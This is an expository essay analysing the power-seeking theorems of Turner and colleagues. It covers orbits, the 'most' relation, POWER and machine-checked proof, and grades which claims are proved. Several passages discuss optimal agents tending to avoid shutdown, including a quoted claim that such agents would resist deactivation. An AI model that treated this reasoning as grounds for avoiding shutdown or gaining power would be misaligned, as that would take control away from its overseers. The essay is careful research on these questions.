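# How precise are the power-seeking theorems? Exact statements, informal readings and prospects for machine-checked proof

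## The two papers, their basic objects and what machine-checking means

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about whether agents with very different goals would still tend to make some of the same choices, especially choices that keep many later options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved a set of such results for agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to agents that need not be optimal. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Much of the interest in the theorems comes from outside mathematics, because if most goals favour staying switched on, people who build capable AI systems have a reason to worry about whether they could switch them off. How far the theorems support this worry depends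 on their exact definitions and hypotheses.

### The informal claim

In the 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro conjectured that highly intelligent goal-directed systems might have an incentive to gain power, because power would help them achieve their goals. In a leading statement of the idea, Nick Bostrom (2012) claimed that certain instrumental values (things worth having for the sake of something else) raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is usually called the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that it combines a claim about goals (some things help with most of them) with a claim about agents (many of them will pursue those things). He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but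 he would still not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), an early draft of the theorems, gives an everyday illustration. Someone who must quickly reach a randomly selected point on Earth will probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. Steven Pinker, however, had argued that thinking does not imply subjugating, and other researchers regarded talk of power-seeking machines as anthropomorphism. Turner proposed to replace this exchange of intuitions with a mathematical question about how many goals make a given action optimal in a fixed environment.

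### From the 2019 draft to the 2022 paper

Turner wrote the 2019 draft alone. It covered only deterministic environments and assumed that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that no state is favoured at the start. The NeurIPS paper, written with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, drops both restrictions. It allows random transitions. Instead of a single neutral distribution, it takes an arbitrary reward function (or a distribution over reward functions, which must be bounded for some results) and compares it with its orbit, the set of all versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

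The claims also became more careful. In 2019 Turner wrote that the sceptics' positions "are contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". In the later text, Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli began from two limits of that work. Agents in the real world do not observe everything, and training need not produce anything close to an optimal policy. They therefore replaced "the optimal policy for a reward function" with a decision function, which takes a set of outcomes and a parameter and returns a number, typically the probability that the agent brings about one of those outcomes. The parameter may be a reward function, but it can also be as simple as a whole number from one to six. The theorem requires the decision function to be retargetable, which means roughly that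 rearranging the parameter can turn a choice of one set of outcomes into a choice of the other. A function that picks the same outcome whatever the parameter is not retargetable. An algorithm that returns optimal policies is retargetable if the environment has the right symmetries, and in this sense the 2021 results are a special case. The 2022 paper isolates a counting argument that does not require an MDP, while the 2021 paper shows when an MDP has the symmetry that the argument requires.

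Turner has since changed his view of the work. In May 2023, he added a note to his blog post about the early results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He objects that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, though he considers the 2022 paper more realistic. Proofs can settle whether the technical claims are correct, but their relevance to alignment depends on how training shapes an AI system.

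### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of an agent that moves between situations, called states, by taking actions. In the 2021 paper, it has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. A state must include everything that affects what happens next. In the video game Pac-Man, which both papers use as an example, the state is roughly the whole game screen, including the ghosts. An MDP without a specified reward is called "rewardless".

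A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The main theorems of 2021 concern stationary deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, the same one on every visit. A finite MDP with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ of them. An agent that flips coins to choose its actions does not follow such a policy, nor does one that waits in a state for five steps and then leaves, unless the state records the time. The restriction does not lower the best achievable value, because a finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy of this kind.

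The discount rate $\gamma$ determines how much future rewards count. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one at $\gamma = 0.5$, and about 98 per cent as much at $\gamma = 0.99$. Turner colloquially calls agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 "farsighted".

The 2021 paper uses state-based reward functions, which assign one real number to each state. These numbers can be written as a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per state. A reward for reaching a town by a particular road does not fit this format unless the state includes the road taken.

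The least familiar object is the visit distribution. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ takes the agent from $s_0$ to $s_1$, then to $s_2$, where it stays for ever. Its discounted visits are 1 for $s_0$, $\gamma$ for $s_1$ and $\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for $s_2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. In general,

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

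where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ when the agent starts at $s$, and $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is the vector with a 1 for that state and 0 everywhere else. The expectation is there for environments with chance. The entries always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, not to 1, so the word "distribution" is slightly loose. The 2019 draft held $\gamma$ fixed. The 2021 paper treats $\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}$ as a function of $\gamma$, which allows a single statement to cover every discount rate. The set of all visit distribution functions available from $s$ is $\mathcal{F}(s)$, and this set is what the theorems mean by the agent's options at $s$.

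The value of a policy is then a simple product:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^{\top}\mathbf{r}.$$

The product of $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ is the sum, over all states, of the discounted time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there. The optimal value is the largest such product over the vectors $\mathbf{f}$ in $\mathcal{F}(s)$. This formulation, which predates Turner's use of it, separates what the environment permits (the vectors in $\mathcal{F}(s)$) from what the agent wants (the vector $\mathbf{r}$). The theorems rely centrally on the fact that permuting the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ in the same way leaves their product unchanged. A relabelling that maps one set of options into another therefore maps any reward function that favours the first set to one that values the second set just as highly.

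### The example environment

The 2021 paper repeatedly uses the environment in its figure 1, which has eight states and deterministic transitions. The agent starts at $\star$ and can move to any of three states. One is $\varnothing$, a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which represents shutdown. Going left leads to $\ell_{\triangleleft}$, the entrance of a room with two further states, $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ and $\ell_{\swarrow}$. Going right leads to $r_{\triangleright}$, the entrance of a room with $r_{\nearrow}$ and $r_{\searrow}$. Once inside a room, the agent cannot return to $\star$.

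The rooms differ in a single respect. On the right, the agent can stay in either of the two inner states or move to the other one. On the left it can stay in $\ell_{\swarrow}$, but from $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ it has to move on to $\ell_{\swarrow}$. The states that matter for later comparisons are $\ell_{\swarrow}$, $r_{\searrow}$ and $\varnothing$, with the following options:

| Starting state | Behaviour | Visit distribution |
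|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | stay | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{\varnothing}$ |
| $\ell_{\swarrow}$ | stay | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{\ell_{\swarrow}}$ |
| $\ell_{\swarrow}$ | alternate with $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\left(\mathbf{e}_{\ell_{\swarrow}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{\ell_{\nwarrow}}\right)$ |
| $r_{\searrow}$ | stay | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{r_{\searrow}}$ |
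| $r_{\searrow}$ | alternate with $r_{\nearrow}$ | $\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\left(\mathbf{e}_{r_{\searrow}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{r_{\nearrow}}\right)$ |
| $r_{\searrow}$ | move to $r_{\nearrow}$ and stay | $\mathbf{e}_{r_{\searrow}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{r_{\nearrow}}$ |

Swapping the label $\ell_{\swarrow}$ with $r_{\searrow}$ and $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ with $r_{\nearrow}$ turns the two options on the left into two of the three on the right. The third option on the right, moving to $r_{\nearrow}$ and staying there, has no counterpart on the left.

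The 2021 paper calls an option "dominated" if no reward function makes it uniquely best. Alternating on the right is dominated because its visit distribution is a weighted average of the other two, with weight $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ on staying and $1/(1+\gamma)$ on moving, so its return never exceeds the higher of theirs. Alternating on the left is not dominated. It is the only way to collect the reward at $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ more than once, and it is uniquely best whenever $\ell_{\nwarrow}$ has the higher reward.

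Thorstad considers an agent that assigns reward 3 to $\varnothing$, 2 to each inner state on the left, 1 to each inner state on the right and 0 to the rest. From $\star$, shutting down is worth $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the best policy on the left $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ and the best on the right $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ these come to 27, 16.2 and 8.1, so the agent shuts itself down. No theorem in either paper rules this out, because the theorems concern how many rearrangements of the agent's rewards would lead to a different choice.

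### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which a user writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core of the program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by a fixed set of rules. Who found the proof and how plausible the result looks don't affect the check. In printed proofs, mathematicians write "similarly" or "without loss of generality" and rely on readers to fill the gaps, which readers can usually do.

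The example environment contains a small error that machine-checking would catch. To show that $r_{\searrow}$ offers strictly more than $\ell_{\swarrow}$, Turner and colleagues cite the vector $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbf{e}_{r_{\nearrow}}$ as an option available at $r_{\searrow}$, but it is not in $\mathcal{F}(r_{\searrow})$. An agent that starts at $r_{\searrow}$ has already spent one step there, so every visit distribution in $\mathcal{F}(r_{\searrow})$ has an entry of at least 1 for that state, and this vector has a 0. Replacing the vector with the last line of the table fixes the argument. A reader may well miss the slip without harm, but a proof assistant would reject the step because the false membership claim cannot be proved.

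The kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its English title suggests, and consistently renaming a term throughout the file would not affect whether the proofs pass. One of the main 2021 results is titled "States with 'more options' have more POWER", where POWER is, roughly, the average over many reward functions of how well an agent can do from a state. The formal statement has no "options" in the everyday sense, and "have more" stands for an inequality that need not hold for every reward distribution.

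A verified theorem can also fail to express what was intended in less obvious ways. A user may enter a definition incorrectly and then prove a correct theorem about the wrong object. Or the hypotheses may be so strong that no environment satisfies them, which makes the theorem vacuously true. The usual safeguard is to verify some examples alongside the theorem. Here that would mean formally proving that the figure 1 environment meets the hypotheses and that the option sets computed from the definitions match those in the table. Such examples make a misreading less likely, but people must still judge whether the definitions capture the intended idea.

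### Three grades of claim

The two papers mix theorems with arguments about video games and remarks about future AI systems, so it helps to sort their claims by the kind of support each one has.

A claim counts as *proved as stated* if the papers contain a formal statement of it and a written proof of that statement. A claim can receive this grade even if its proof contains errors, which a proof assistant can help find.

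A claim is *argued semi-formally* if the reasoning uses the formal definitions but relies on premises or steps that the paper does not prove. Turner and Tadepalli use the term "semi-formal" for an argument about the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A player who leaves the first room can see far more screens, so an agent that maximizes the reward of the final screen should leave the room under most reward functions. An appendix gives the detailed analysis for this idealized agent, which moves the claim up to the first grade. Their argument about trained agents stays in the second grade because it relies on an unproved assumption that the learning algorithm explores well enough to find a sword in a later room. From this they infer that swapping the rewards for sword and key, which is an exact operation, would draw the agent out of the first room.

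The third grade, *asserted in prose*, covers claims with no formal counterpart in the papers, and the authors often mark them as such. For example, Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that optimal policies with $\gamma$ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but their formal model contains no other agents.

A conclusion that rests on several steps takes the grade of the weakest. The 2021 discussion of shutdown includes a step of each grade. The authors prove that policies which maximize long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state that the agent could occupy for ever, provided that it could reach another such state. They then represent shutdown as a terminal state and conclude that in many such situations these policies tend to avoid it. This step is semi-formal because it depends on how one models the task. Finally, they write that such agents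 "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", which belongs to the third grade because it is about real machines and their designers.

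## How the theorems define "most"

Both papers make claims about "most" reward functions or "most" parameters. In everyday use, "most" means more than half, which requires a group whose members can be counted. Even with two states there are uncountably many reward functions, and in the figure 1 environment as many favour going left as going right, in the set-theoretic sense. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the reward functions into finite families, called orbits, and count within each family.

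### Permutations and orbits

A permutation $\phi$ of the states is a one-to-one relabelling that sends each state $s$ to a state $\phi(s)$. Applied to a reward function $R$, it moves the reward at $s$ to $\phi(s)$:

$$(\phi\cdot R)(\phi(s)) = R(s).$$

In vector form, $\phi\cdot R$ is $\mathbf{P}_\phi\mathbf{r}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{P}_\phi$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ when $i=\phi(j)$ and a 0 elsewhere. Applying $\phi$ moves the rewards but doesn't change the environment, so the same corridors connect the same rooms.

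Suppose that $R$ gives reward 1 to each of the two inner states on the left of figure 1 and 0 to every other state. An agent at $\ell_{\swarrow}$ can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$, while an agent at $r_{\searrow}$ gets nothing, because it cannot cross to the left-hand room. Exchanging the inner states of the two rooms moves the rewards to the right-hand room and swaps the two optimal values.

The orbit of $R$ is the set of distinct reward functions that can be produced from it by permuting the states. Thorstad's shutdown example assigns reward 3 to one state, 2 to two states, 1 to two states and 0 to three states. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ permutations of eight states, but exchanging two equal rewards changes nothing, so the orbit has only $40{,}320/(1!\,2!\,2!\,3!) = 1{,}680$ elements. Each element arises from exactly 24 permutations, so percentages are the same whether one counts permutations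 or orbit elements.

The 2021 definitions also apply to probability distributions over reward functions. Drawing a reward vector from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and applying $\mathbf{P}_\phi$ to it gives a vector with a new distribution, the pushforward $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}$. The orbit of $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all its pushforwards under permutations. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the rewards of two states, the orbit generally has two elements, the original and its mirror image with the two rewards exchanged. A single reward function is treated as a degenerate distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. If that function gives reward 1 at $s$ and 0 elsewhere, the orbit has one element for each state.

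### The relation

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two functions that assign a real number to each distribution. For instance, $f_1(\mathcal{D})$ might be the probability that going right is optimal, and $f_2(\mathcal{D})$ the probability that going left is. Let $\mathfrak{D}$ be a class of distributions. The relation that Turner and colleagues define, in short $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$, requires the following of each $\mathcal{D}$ in $\mathfrak{D}$:

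$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit of }\mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}'\in \text{orbit of }\mathcal{D} : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|.$$

They compare this to a vote in which each element of the orbit votes for whichever function is strictly larger there, and abstains if the two are equal. The relation holds if $f_1$ wins or ties the vote in every orbit.

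The requirement applies to each orbit separately, so the relation fails if even one orbit has more votes against $f_1$ than for it, however well $f_1$ does elsewhere. The condition is strong in this respect but weak in another, because it ignores the size of differences. If $f_1$ takes the values 1, 1, 0 on an orbit of three elements and $f_2$ takes the values 0, 0, 100, then $f_1$ wins by two votes to one although its average is far lower.

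If the relation holds, then $f_1 \geq f_2$ on at least half of every orbit. The elements with $f_1 < f_2$ do not outnumber those with $f_1 > f_2$, so they make up at most half of the orbit, and $f_1 \geq f_2$ on all the others. This condition is weaker than the definition, so it is not an accurate paraphrase. Suppose an orbit has three elements, with $f_1 = f_2$ on two of them and $f_1 < f_2$ on the third. Then $f_1 \geq f_2$ on two of the three elements, but the relation fails because one element has $f_1 < f_2$ and none has $f_1 > f_2$.

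Turner and Tadepalli use the same relation for parameters of any kind, with an optional factor $n$ that requires at least $n$ times as many parameters to count for the claim as against it. They also allow the set $\Theta$ of admissible parameters to contain only part of an orbit, and then count only that part. The choice of $\Theta$ can therefore decide the result. For example, if $\Theta$ contains only utility functions that rank death highest, every admissible element of every orbit counts in favour of death.

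### The counting lemma

The proofs rest on a short argument that requires no facts about rewards or environments.

**Lemma.** Suppose that, for some permutation $\phi$ and every element $\mathcal{D}'$ of a given orbit, $f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')$ implies $f_1(\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}')$. Then at least as many elements of the orbit satisfy $f_1 > f_2$ as satisfy $f_1 < f_2$.

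*Proof.* Call the elements with $f_1<f_2$ the set $L$ and those with $f_1>f_2$ the set $U$. Applying $\phi$ to an element of the orbit gives another element of the same orbit, because performing one permutation after another is again a permutation. By hypothesis, then, $\phi$ sends every element of $L$ into $U$. It never sends two different elements to the same place: if $\phi\cdot\mathcal{D}' = \phi\cdot\mathcal{D}''$, applying the inverse permutation $\phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives $\mathcal{D}'=\mathcal{D}''$. So $U$ contains a separate element for each element of $L$. The orbit is finite, with at most $|\mathcal{S}|!$ elements, and hence $|L|\leq|U|$. ∎

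If such a $\phi$ exists for every orbit in the class, the "most" relation follows. The published theorems use self-inverse permutations to establish the hypothesis, but the permutation does not have to be its own inverse. The hypothesis must cover the whole orbit.

The same permutation must work for all of $L$. Consider the orbit consisting of the reward functions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and suppose that only $(1,0,0)$ favours $f_1$ while the other two count against it. Swapping the first two entries of $(0,1,0)$ gives $(1,0,0)$, and so does swapping the first and last entries of $(0,0,1)$. Each element that counts against $f_1$ can therefore be rearranged into one that favours it, even though the elements against outnumber those in favour by two to one. So showing that a shutdown-seeking agent's rewards can always be rearranged to keep it switched on would not prove that "most"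 rearrangements do so.

### Pac-Man with three outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the argument with a simplified Pac-Man game that ends when the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. The orbit has six elements.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
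| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Survival gets four votes and death gets two. Swapping the utilities of death and cherry turns the two death rows into the two cherry rows, so the lemma applies, but this swap alone shows only that survival gets at least two votes. The other two come from swapping death and apple, which turns the death rows into the apple rows. The $n$-fold version is based on this idea of using several swaps. No permutation could turn all the survival rows into death rows, since four rows cannot map one-to-one into two.

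Replacing 10, 5 and 0 with any other three different utilities changes the entries in the table, but the result is still four to two in every such orbit.

### Ties

Suppose the utilities are 1, 1 and 0. The orbit now has three elements. When death has utility 0, both fruits are better, so an optimal agent chooses survival. In the other two cases, death and one of the fruits tie for best, so an optimal agent could choose either. The relation holds because no element strictly favours death, though only a third of the orbit strictly favours survival.

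The effect grows with the number of outcomes that share the top utility. If one of $d$ outcomes is death and $m\geq 2$ of the $d$ tie for best, death is outside the top group in a fraction $(d-m)/d$ of the orbit. Survival is strictly better in that fraction, and in the rest death ties with at least one surviving outcome. If 90 out of 100 outcomes tie for best, survival is strictly better in only 10 per cent of the orbit. Reward functions that only penalize a few bad outcomes have this form. For each of them, some optimal choice still leads to survival, but it would be wrong to conclude that most of them give the agent a reason to avoid death.

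Whether an element abstains also depends on the function in the comparison. The optimality indicator equals 1 for a set of outcomes if the set contains a best outcome, so death and survival can both score 1. Take death and three ways of surviving, with utilities 1, 1, 1 and 0, so that the orbit has four elements. Under the optimality indicator, the element that gives death utility 0 votes for survival and the other three abstain. Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that picks at random among its best outcomes. When death is among the three best outcomes, this agent survives with probability 2/3 and dies with probability 1/3, so the three elements that abstained now vote for survival too.

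The 2022 paper contains a small misstatement about a similar case. It has tables for four kinds of agent with the Pac-Man utilities 10, 5 and 0, and according to their shared caption, two-thirds of the columns in each table strictly favour survival. This is right for three of the agents. The fourth is a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. Two outcomes always reach it. In the two columns out of six where death has utility 0, the agent certainly survives. In the other four, it chooses between death and one fruit with equal probability. Two columns therefore strictly favour survival, none strictly favour death and four are ties. The theorem is unaffected, since two is at least twice zero, but "two-thirds" is wrong for strict preference.

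### What "the converse does not hold" asserts

The relation allows ties, so $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ and $f_2 \geq_{\text{most}} f_1$ can both be true. Several of the 2021 results therefore have a second part. Under an extra condition, typically that the larger set of options contains a useful one with no counterpart in the smaller set, "the converse $\leq_{\text{most}}$ statement does not hold". The converse is a claim about all orbits, so one exception makes it false. The second part therefore asserts that at least one orbit, not necessarily every orbit, has strictly more elements with $f_1 > f_2$ than with $f_1 < f_2$.

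The example environment shows how much this definition of "most" allows. Turner and colleagues prove that going right from $\star$ is optimal for most reward functions compared with going left, and that the converse does not hold. One orbit consists of the eight reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the others. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, only going right is optimal if the rewarded state is one of the three on the right, and only going left is optimal if it is one of the three on the left. If it is $\star$, every action is equally good, and if it is $\varnothing$, neither left nor right is optimal. Right and left therefore tie on this orbit, with each the only optimal action for three of the eight functions.

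Now let a single state have reward $-1$ and the others 0. An agent going left can avoid $\ell_{\nwarrow}$, because the entrance $\ell_{\triangleleft}$ also leads directly to $\ell_{\swarrow}$, where it can stay. It cannot avoid $\ell_{\triangleleft}$ or, in the long run, $\ell_{\swarrow}$. An agent going right can avoid either inner state by staying in the other, so it cannot avoid the penalty only when the penalty is at the entrance $r_{\triangleright}$.

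| Orbit | Only right is optimal | Only left is optimal | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 at one state | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward −1 at one state | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The orbit in the second row is the kind of exception that the second part requires. Among agents with a single goal state, as in the first row, the extra option on the right creates no tendency to go right.

The published proofs use distributions over reward functions as exceptions, rather than single reward functions. These distributions draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous, bounded distribution, and the proofs show that the inequality is strict for all of them. The advantage is therefore strict when averaged over randomly drawn rewards, but this does not imply that it is strict in the orbit of any particular reward function.

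### Pairwise results do not chain

The symbol $\geq_{\text{most}}$ looks like an ordinary inequality, and a reader may expect that $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ and $f_2 \geq_{\text{most}} f_3$ together give $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_3$. They do not. Consider an orbit with three elements and the following values:

| | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $f_2$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
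| $f_3$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Here $f_1$ beats $f_2$ in elements 1 and 3, $f_2$ beats $f_3$ in elements 1 and 2, and $f_3$ beats $f_1$ in elements 2 and 3. Each wins one comparison by two elements to one, so the three form a cycle. Such a cycle can also occur in elections with three candidates, where it is called Condorcet's paradox.

Such values can come from an ordinary decision problem. Suppose each of three actions leads by chance to one of three outcomes. The first action has probabilities 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, the second 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6, and the third 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. There are three reward functions, each of which gives reward 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the other two. The expected rewards of the actions are then the numbers in the table divided by 6. If the class $\mathfrak{D}$ contains only these three reward functions, the first action has a higher expected reward than the second for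 most of them. The same is true of the second action compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a limited substitute for transitivity. If $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$, and if $f_0 \geq f_1$ and $f_2 \geq f_3$ for every parameter, not only for most of them, then $f_0 \geq_{\text{most}} f_3$.

A related mistake is to combine two "most" claims into one. In the table, $f_1>f_2$ and $f_2>f_3$ each hold for two elements, but both hold only in element 1. Turner and colleagues show that $\varnothing$ usually has less POWER than $\ell_{\swarrow}$, and that $\ell_{\swarrow}$ usually has less than $r_{\searrow}$. They warn in a footnote that this does not establish the whole ranking for most distributions, because different elements of the orbit may support each half of it. The comparison between $\varnothing$ and $r_{\searrow}$ needs a separate proof,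 which the same proposition supplies.

### The relation as a statement about probability

Saying that agents "tend" to do something suggests probability, and the relation has an exact probabilistic equivalent for single reward functions. A prior here is a probability distribution that expresses someone's beliefs about which reward function an agent has. It is *exchangeable* if no permutation of the states changes it, so that a reward function and all its rearrangements are equally likely.

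**Claim.** Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be functions of a single reward function. Then $f_1\geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ holds over all reward functions if and only if every exchangeable prior satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big(f_1(R) > f_2(R)\big) \;\geq\; \mathbb{P}\big(f_1(R) < f_2(R)\big).$$

*Proof.* Suppose first that the inequality holds for every exchangeable prior. Choose any reward function and give each element of its orbit the same probability. Permutations shuffle the elements of the orbit, so this prior is exchangeable. Each probability in the inequality is then a vote count divided by the size of the orbit, so the inequality becomes the definition of the relation for that orbit.

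For the other direction, suppose that the relation holds, and let the prior be exchangeable. Draw $R$ from the prior and, independently, draw a permutation $\Phi$ with all permutations equally likely. Whichever permutation comes up, $\Phi\cdot R$ has the same distribution as $R$. Now hold $R$ fixed. Since each element of its orbit arises from the same number of permutations, $\Phi\cdot R$ is equally likely to be any of them. Given $R$, the probability of a vote in favour is therefore the share of votes in favour in the orbit, which by assumption is at least the share of votes against. Averaging over $R$ preserves the inequality. ∎

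The proof assumes that the sets of reward functions with $f_1>f_2$ and with $f_1<f_2$ are measurable, meaning they can be assigned probabilities. Readers of a printed proof usually grant this, but a user of a proof assistant would have to state it as an assumption or prove it.

For priors that are not exchangeable, the relation alone does not determine which side is more probable. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the prior puts probability 0.9 on the utilities in the first row of the table and 0.02 on each of the other five. Death is then best with probability 0.92 and survival with probability 0.08, although survival is best for most members of every orbit with three different utilities. A stronger conclusion requires a limit on how uneven the prior is. If no reward function is more than $K$ times as probable as another in its orbit, then the probability of "in favour" is at least $1/K$ times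 that of "against". When $K$ is near 1, the prior is almost exchangeable. In the example, $K$ is 45, so the bound guarantees only that the probability that survival is best is at least $1/45$ of the probability that death is best.

### One-element orbits and the counting measure

In most of the 2021 results, the functions take distributions as inputs, so the orbit elements being counted are themselves distributions. If a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is exchangeable, no permutation changes it, so its orbit has only one element and $f_1\geq_{\text{most}}f_2$ reduces to $f_1(\mathcal{D})\geq f_2(\mathcal{D})$.

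Turner and colleagues note this for reward that is independent and identically distributed (IID) across states, which Turner assumed throughout the 2019 draft. His early results could therefore compare probabilities directly, without any notion of "most". Extending the theory to arbitrary distributions replaced those definite comparisons with a count of how many rearranged distributions fall on each side of the comparison.

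Exchangeable distributions do not have to be IID. If we choose one state at random and give it reward $-1$, the distribution is exchangeable, but the rewards of different states are not independent. In the figure 1 environment, the earlier count shows that under this distribution going right is optimal with probability 7/8 and going left with probability 6/8. The difference of 1/8 matches the margin of two votes to one in an orbit of eight. They must match because, for functions that take only the values 0 and 1, ties cancel out, so the difference between the probabilities that $f_1$ and $f_2$ equal 1 is the probability of $f_1>f_2$ minus the probability of $f_1<f_2$.

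The other extreme is a reward function that is already known. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not hinge on such uncertainty", since they also cover degenerate distributions, which put all probability on one function. This is formally correct, but the results then give only a count over the rearrangements of the known function, and don't show whether that function is itself an exception.

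In another footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" and the voting analogy give every element of an orbit equal weight (the counting measure), and that people may in practice be more likely to specify some elements than others. In their discussion they write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when their conditions hold. By the equivalence above, this inference is sound if "without prior information" means an exchangeable prior and "expect" means "at least as likely as not, leaving ties aside". Turner and colleagues add that people do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether real objectives resemble draws from an exchangeable prior is an empirical question.

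Equal weights also depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. With one death outcome and two fruits, survival is optimal for two-thirds of the utility functions in any orbit with distinct utilities. In their treatment of Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues let the "game over" state show the final configuration of the maze, so dying in different places can lead to different terminal states. If the player could reach ten such states and only two fruits, death would be optimal for five-sixths of the utility functions in such an orbit.

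## POWER and the copy conditions at any discount rate

Turner and colleagues use the "most" relation, which compares two functions, to compare the POWER of two states or actions and to compare the probabilities that two actions are optimal. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 cover these comparisons at every discount rate, provided the environment has a strict kind of symmetry.

### The formula for POWER

One philosophical account treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ measures how well an agent starting at $s$ can do by the standard of $R$, so its average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions is a natural first measure of power. This average has two flaws. It includes the reward for being at $s$ at the start, which the agent cannot influence, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues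 correct both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

POWER averages the optimal value over reward functions, so the agent knows its goal and picks the best option for each reward function separately. If the agent had to use a single policy for all reward functions, and every state had an average reward of 1/2, then every option would have an average value of 1/2 and having more options would make no difference.

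Subtracting $R(s)$ removes only the reward for the first time step. If the agent stays at $s$ or returns to it, the rewards from those later visits still count.

The entries of a visit distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Removing the first visit to $s$ leaves a total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ scales to 1. For each reward function, the result is therefore a weighted average of state rewards, so POWER can never exceed the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. It equals that value if the agent can move from $s$ to any state in one step and can stay wherever it goes.

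The definition requires the reward distribution to have bounded support, meaning that some finite interval contains every reward it can produce. This guarantees that the expectation exists, but the requirement is stronger than necessary. Independent Gaussian rewards have unbounded support, so the theorems about POWER do not formally cover them, even though their POWER would be well defined.

The formula for POWER divides by zero at $\gamma = 0$, and the optimal value is usually infinite at $\gamma = 1$, so Turner and colleagues define POWER at these endpoints by limits. POWER tends to the average of the best expected reward on the next step as $\gamma$ approaches 0, and to the average of the best long-run reward per step as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

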